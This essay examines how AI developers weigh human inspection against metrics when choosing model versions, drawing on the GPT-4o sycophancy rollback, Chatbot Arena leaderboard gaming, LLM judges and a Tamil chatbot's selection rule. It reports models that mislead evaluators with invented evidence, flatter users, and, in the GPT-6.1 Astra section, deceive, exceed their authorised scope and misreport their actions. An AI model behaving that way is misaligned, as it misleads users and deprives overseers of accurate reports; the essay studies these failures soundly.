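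The evaluators remained careful with the later model's outputs. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540 for the earlier model, and wrote slightly more tests. The later model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong answers about passages contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer of the contradictions that a hurried reader looks for.

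Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that study's training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model, and the reward models never saw the passages at all. The model therefore could rarely learn to answer correctly, and its reward depended on how convincing its answers sounded. In their own runs, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

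They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. In another version, they kept the newer model and the written reasoning but again shortened the passages for the model and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the lack of a reasoning step must also have affected the original result.

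*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defended their setup as realistic. They argued that many companies also cut long inputs and that human raters often can't check a long document either. This fairly describes some human supervision, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits. The critique makes the study weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

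The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the evidence about people less, because they didn't repeat the human study. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the later models, whatever caused those models to write as they did. The programming result is also more secure. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

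### Confidence, agreement, length and style

Raters can reward the wrong things even in ordinary training setups. Wen and colleagues cite separate studies in which people approved flawed responses because they were assertive, agreed with the user or were long. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Someone who compares checkpoints on questions about their own opinions is likely to favor the one that agrees with them.

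Rewarding agreement doesn't always make a trained model more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth, when sycophantic responses are more common among the current model's high-reward responses than among all its responses. For example, if 20% of all its responses to a set of prompts are sycophantic but 35% of the highest-scoring ones are, training on those scores should increase sycophancy. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the two shares.

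A model can receive higher ratings while using more misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test of product recommendations, it also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. On political questions, the increases were smaller, about 4 to 10 percentage points.

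### Submitting many variants to a public vote

Public voting sites have more people judging outputs than any developer could hire, but developers can exploit the sites by entering many candidates. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Developers could test unreleased models under false names, see their scores, and publish only the best. Among models tested between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

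*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of the effect of luck, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model were submitted to LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped. This is true, but the luckier copy still ranked higher. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants with intervals that wide, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

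Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and found much larger gains of about 50 to 100 points. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its estimate is plausible, because the top score among 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each would be about 14 points too high.

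New votes after release would remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not a bias that the voters share. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. Whether it is positive depends on how closely those preferences match what users need for real work.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, and people who tried the public release wondered why, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version on the leaderboard was different. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The voters may have judged its responses accurately, but their votes were weak evidence about the model Meta released to the public.

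Developers can also train on the voters' prompts. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, and the resulting model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that this benchmark uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's win rate among human voters would rise as much.

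The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some rules. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays marked preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Developers who list a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. They can still test several private variants and withdraw any of them without publishing its score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Developers value this kind of testing, since *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of $100 million.

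### A/B tests as choice by mass approval

An A/B test draws on even more people, many of whom don't know they are taking part. If a company gives two versions to a million users each, and about half of each group returns the next week, the difference in return rates has a standard error of only 0.07 percentage points. The result is very precise but may measure the wrong thing, which is almost the opposite of a vibe check's weakness.

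Companies can ask users to rate responses, but how many users return is easier to measure and more closely related to revenue. A more helpful chatbot should keep more of its users, but a chatbot might also keep them by flattering them, ending every answer by suggesting another question, seldom admitting ignorance, encouraging emotional attachment or not mentioning a competitor's free feature. If a company releases only the versions that raise retention, it may unintentionally select for these habits. Such habits can reach the public, as when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and then withdrew it because it flattered users too much.

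One A/B test has little influence on a model, because a decision to accept or reject an update carries at most one bit of information. Such tests have therefore probably done little to shape chatbots so far. Their influence would grow if companies constantly tested small changes and kept only those that raised retention. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for such experiments, in September 2025. A team can limit the risk of selecting for retention by measuring flattery and unnecessary follow-up questions separately, and rejecting a version that increases them along with retention.

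### LLM judges and human raters

LLM judges can read far more outputs than people can, and some researchers think they already judge them as well as people do. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of agreement between people on subjective tasks. Newer measurements have given more mixed results.

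Many of them use Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between pairs of human experts. Kappa with the majority of human raters was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, so the newer model closed almost half of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the experts.

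These figures overstate the judge's performance relative to the experts, because the study compared the judge with a majority vote but compared the experts with each other. Suppose two people and an LLM judge each have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality and make independent errors. The two people's ratings will correlate at only 0.49, but the judge will correlate at close to 0.7 with the average of many such people, because averaging removes their errors. The judge will therefore look better than the people even though it is equally good. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) likewise finds that pooling human ratings often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass people on items where the raters disagree.

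Agreement also varies greatly between tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters for image generation, but only 0.17 for writing outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a group of LLM judges with people on 300 responses. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a response was and 0.14 for how deferential it was. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, so judges are more useful for comparing checkpoints than for grading single responses. But deference is close to flattery, so the low correlation for deference is a reason not to rely on a general-purpose judge to detect flattery.

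LLM judges and people both prefer long answers, but some of their other errors differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that LLM judges favour their own outputs and are affected by the order in which they see two responses, and that LLM essay graders penalise small errors that people overlook. Developers can correct for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders, and can use a judge from a different model family. They still need people to check a sample of the verdicts, preferably with time to look up the facts.

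## What developers report when inspection and metrics disagreed

Developers seldom explain why they released one version of a model rather than another. OpenAI did in May 2025, days after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of its testers had felt something was wrong with the update, but the metrics looked good and the company released it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

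OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release. Offline evaluations score the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers spend time talking to it, which the company calls a vibe check. Safety evaluations mainly test whether malicious users can get harmful help, but also cover how the model answers questions on subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the candidate, and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. At the time, the safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

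The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. Users who give a thumbs-up are rating responses to their own prompts. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and suspects that this model was too easy to over-optimise.

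Changes that look harmless separately can combine badly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main reward gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have weight $w$, the total reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

| Weight on user ratings | Honest response | Flattering response |
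|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 0.2, one change that adds 0.1 leaves the honest response ahead. Two such changes put the flattering response ahead, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely instead of less. A team that tested each change separately would have seen the honest response ahead both times.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update had generally good offline scores, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update because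 of the good results from users.

The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. Training had rewarded the model for responses that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups, so users' liking for flattery would have raised both the reward and the test score. The test also measured preferences and usage, but these came from the same users and could easily have the same bias.

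The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

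User feedback had therefore supported the update in the A/B test and then helped get it withdrawn within days of its release. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Averages may also have hidden the harm. For example, if 99% of conversations improve from a rating of 0.80 to 0.82 and the other 1% fall to zero, the average still rises to 0.81. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one bad conversation in a hundred would have affected millions of people.

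### Whether the testers' doubts should have stopped the launch

OpenAI accepts blame both for lacking a relevant metric and for overruling its testers. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process. It says that the launch was "the wrong call" and that the testers were noticing a problem its other measurements had missed.

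Lambert puts more weight on the missing measurement, but also thinks researchers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He quotes Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." This is too strong as a general rule, since in the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, formulas did better than overall impressions much more often than they did worse.

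The testers warned that the model seemed "slightly off" but didn't identify what was wrong. The phrase could mean that a model flatters people, uses too many exclamation marks, or only sounds unfamiliar. How seriously to take such a remark depends on how often testers make it about updates that turn out fine.

Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault and testers object to 80% of those. If they also object to 30% of sound updates, an update they object to has a 12% chance of having a serious fault, and a company that always followed their objections would hold back about seven sound updates for every faulty one. If they object to only 5% of sound updates, the chance is 46%. One case in which the testers were right isn't enough to tell which of these rates is closer to the truth.

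OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days, rather than cancelling it, to test whether the doubts were justified. For example, it could have written 200 prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion or describes a rash plan, and counted how often the old and new versions went along with it. A rise from 20% to 40% would have been more than four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Ignoring the testers and lacking the right metric were the same failure, because the testers' unease was the best available clue to which metric was missing.

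The testers may also have tried the wrong prompts. OpenAI says deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus, although many people had started to use ChatGPT for it. Lambert suggests that people at leading laboratories don't represent the average user well because they use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models. He also asks whether the withdrawn model might have been a much better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, testers who asked it for help with code would have found little wrong with it.

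OpenAI had received other warnings earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, researchers from OpenAI and MIT also published a study of users' well-being that combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long trial of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea stalled for months. These warnings came before the April update, so they are not evidence about that version. Because the study was quantitative, it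 complicates the view that OpenAI simply preferred numbers to impressions.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to value hands-on testing more and to add tests for sycophancy. These commitments don't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to block a launch. Unless someone sets that threshold beforehand, a manager who wants to launch can dismiss the doubts as minor.

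### A rule that no checkpoint satisfied

Developers can decide in advance when to use metrics and when to use human inspection, based on how much human effort each takes. When Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it used reward-model scores for quick choices between candidates and human evaluation for major versions. This saves a lot of reading, but people see only the candidates that the reward model favoured, so they can reject a bad one but will miss any good model that scored too low.

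Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) went further and wrote down a complete rule. Their paper, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describes building a 2.5-billion-parameter Tamil chatbot from scratch. The three of them couldn't read hundreds of replies from every checkpoint, so an LLM judge did most of the grading, marking each reply as usable or not.

The first author and that judge disagreed about an early choice of checkpoint. Validation loss was nearly identical after each of three epochs of fine-tuning. The judge rated 52 of 100 replies usable after the first epoch and 45 of 100 after the third. The first author, a native Tamil speaker, compared the same two checkpoints on 30 prompts without knowing which was which. He preferred the third epoch on 17 prompts and the first on 8, with 5 ties, and the team kept the third. Neither result was statistically significant. The two tests also measured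 different things, since a checkpoint can produce more usable replies and still lose most direct comparisons.

The judge's scores were noisy even when the model had not changed. The judge found 57 usable replies from a later checkpoint and 45 from the first epoch, which helped the team choose the later checkpoint for a public preview. When the same judge graded that checkpoint's 100 replies three more times, it found 46, 49 and 52 usable, so the original 57 was at least partly luck.

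Kumaresan and colleagues set their rule for choosing the final model's checkpoint before the trial runs that settled the training recipe. An eligible checkpoint had to translate almost as well as the preview model in both directions and use tools at least as well. It also had to pass every item in two small sets of prompts, one about the model's identity and one with messages from people in distress. The team would then choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score. The table shows some of the candidates.

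| Training step | Usable replies (of 100) | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity and distress items |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity items |
| 700 | 46.0 | One identity item |
| 800 | 42.0 | The same item |
| 900 | 45.3 | The same item |
| 1,029 (last) | 42.7 | The same item |

No checkpoint was eligible under the team's selection rule. Every candidate from step 700 onwards failed the same prompt by agreeing with a user who falsely claimed that the model had already said it was Gemma, a Google model. The team waived that prompt, and the rule then selected step 700. The rule still helped, because choosing by chat score alone would have selected step 200, which had failed on messages from people in distress.

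In the first of two further checks, an AI assistant compared replies to 108 messages from the public preview and found that step 700 had fixed some faults and introduced others. For example, step 700 no longer got stuck in loops, but it answered some Tamil requests in English. In the second, the judge compared step 700 with two earlier models on 100 prompts that the team had not given to any model until it had settled on step 700. The team calculated a net preference, the percentage of judgments for step 700 minus the percentage against. The plan required a net preference of at least +10 over each earlier model, with a 95% interval above zero.

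Step 700 scored +30 (14.5 to 45.0) against the preview model and +3 (−12.5 to 18.5) against the other model, so it failed the joint requirement. The first author chose to release it anyway.

That decision looks reasonable. The judge found little difference between step 700 and the second opponent in chat, but step 700 scored 56.9 for translation into Tamil, against 47.6. Following the plan strictly would have withheld a probably better model from users because of one false claim about Gemma and an inconclusive comparison.

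Kumaresan and colleagues list five departures from their plans, including the waiver and the final choice. Because they had a written rule, readers can see where a person overruled it and judge the reasons. Without one, the researchers could have reported the same decision as an unqualified success, citing the best chat score among the late checkpoints and a clear lead over the preview model.

The careful selection may have improved quality very little. In a later exploratory comparison, the judge had no clear preference between step 700 and the last checkpoint, with an interval from −18.5 to +7.0. This matches the finding by Chang and colleagues that the last checkpoint is hard to beat. The comparison provides little evidence about human inspection, since no person rated the released model's replies at scale.

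### What reading found and where it misled

Reading the text helped the Tamil team most when it uncovered faults that no score measured. A program meant to remove text garbled by scanning software had looked safe because it rarely removed clean text in tests. One of its rules caused about half of all rejections, but when people read 41 passages rejected by that rule, they found that 37 were usable. In a separate review, the first author noticed a passage that had collapsed into one repeated letter. An LLM judge had scored a training example based on that passage 0.97 because the answer faithfully copied the only readable words.

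The metric for the chatbot's tool use also missed a problem. After the first round of fine-tuning, the chatbot chose the right tool for 96% of test prompts, but every search result in its training data had been relevant to the question. When the team connected it to a real Wikipedia search, the top result was off-topic for four of five Tamil questions, and the chatbot paraphrased the irrelevant text each time.

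In the first two days of the four-day public preview, about two-thirds of the replies were failures, according to an AI annotator whose labels the team spot-checked. The chatbot answered "hi" with a repeating list of its own topics, and said in Tamil that it couldn't speak Tamil. About half of the messages were greetings, small talk or questions about who the chatbot was, whereas the team's main test set contained requests for things like explanations and advice. The chat scores had therefore measured performance on a different mix of prompts from the one visitors sent.

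Visitors' votes were a poor guide to quality because people voted for fluent replies in incorrect Tamil. OpenAI's thumbs-up data had a similar weakness. Both teams learned more from examining their models' replies than from counting approvals.

Reading outputs can also lead a team to fix only the faults it has noticed. Kumaresan and colleagues wrote new training conversations for the faults they had seen, such as replies to people in distress that gave no helpline number. Over two further rounds of this training, the number of distress prompts that got the helpline number rose from none to 7 of 10. On 50 everyday prompts not used in the repairs, the repaired checkpoint averaged 22.3 usable replies, compared with 21.0 before the repairs and 22.0 for a version trained without the new conversations. The training didn't always fix the targeted faults either. The chatbot still gave a user steps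 for turning off the security logs on an office laptop, despite 47 training examples of refusing that request.

Developers often can't say what is wrong with a model that seems odd. Lambert describes the experience as trying to convince yourself that a model is either good or bad. He says many programmers still considered Claude 3.7 worse than Claude 3.5 New because of hallucinations and strange behaviour. If a team records the prompt and response behind each impression, someone else can check whether the fault recurs.

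### Tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, formal tests led OpenAI to stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

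Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. That strength may be connected to the model's fault, since a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. The measurements of capability and alignment conflicted, and OpenAI based its decision on alignment. The cancellation suggests that OpenAI has, at least once, kept its promise to let deception block a launch.

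A tester who only talks to a model could easily miss these faults, because the way to tell a false report of completed work from a true one is to compare it with a log of what the model did. Someone who checks a few tasks by hand will also usually miss a rare fault. An automated test can cover thousands of tasks, but its grader must be able to recognise a false report.

Formal tests can raise false alarms too. Suppose a company runs 20 independent safety tests on a model that is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline. The chance of at least one false decline is 64%, and the chance of at least two is 26%. Two worse scores are therefore a strong reason to cancel a release only if the declines are large or the company ran few tests. Jain's description of high levels of deception suggests a large effect, but readers would need the scores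 to judge its size.

OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. If OpenAI used the failed tests to guide the new model's training, good results on those tests would be weaker evidence than they would have been for GPT-6.1 Astra. New tests would avoid this problem.

### Which disagreements become public

People remember the GPT-4o case because the testers were right when the metrics were wrong. It isn't evidence that testers are usually right, since a disagreement is much more likely to become public when a launch goes badly.

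In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 updates that score well on metrics but that testers dislike. The testers are right that 20 of them are bad, and the other 80 are good. The company launches half of each group, which is 40 good updates and 10 bad ones.

| | Bad update | Good update |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 10 | 40 |
| Withheld | 10 | 40 |

If half of the bad launches cause a public scandal, outsiders hear about five disagreements, and the testers were right in all five, although they were right in only 20 of the full 100. The 40 good launches attract no attention, because nobody writes about a tester whose worries proved unfounded. The 40 good updates that the company withheld are even harder to learn about. No user tried them, so even the company may never find out that its testers had rejected good models.

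Cancelled releases seldom become public. Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation earlier that day. Because the public never used the model, nobody can compare the harm that the tests predicted with the harm it would have caused.

Hindsight affects the cases that become public. A routine remark before a launch that a model feels slightly off may look like a warning after a rollback. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting its mistake as one that better procedures would fix. The Tamil team's account is less open to hindsight because the team wrote its rules before seeing the results, although it still chose what to publish.

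A company could collect better evidence by asking testers to write down, before each launch, how likely the update is to have a serious fault. It could then compare these forecasts with what happened, and give some of the rejected updates to a small group of informed volunteers. Major releases alone would produce too few cases, since OpenAI counted only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. But OpenAI also tests many minor adjustments separately before combining them, and testers could forecast faults in those too.
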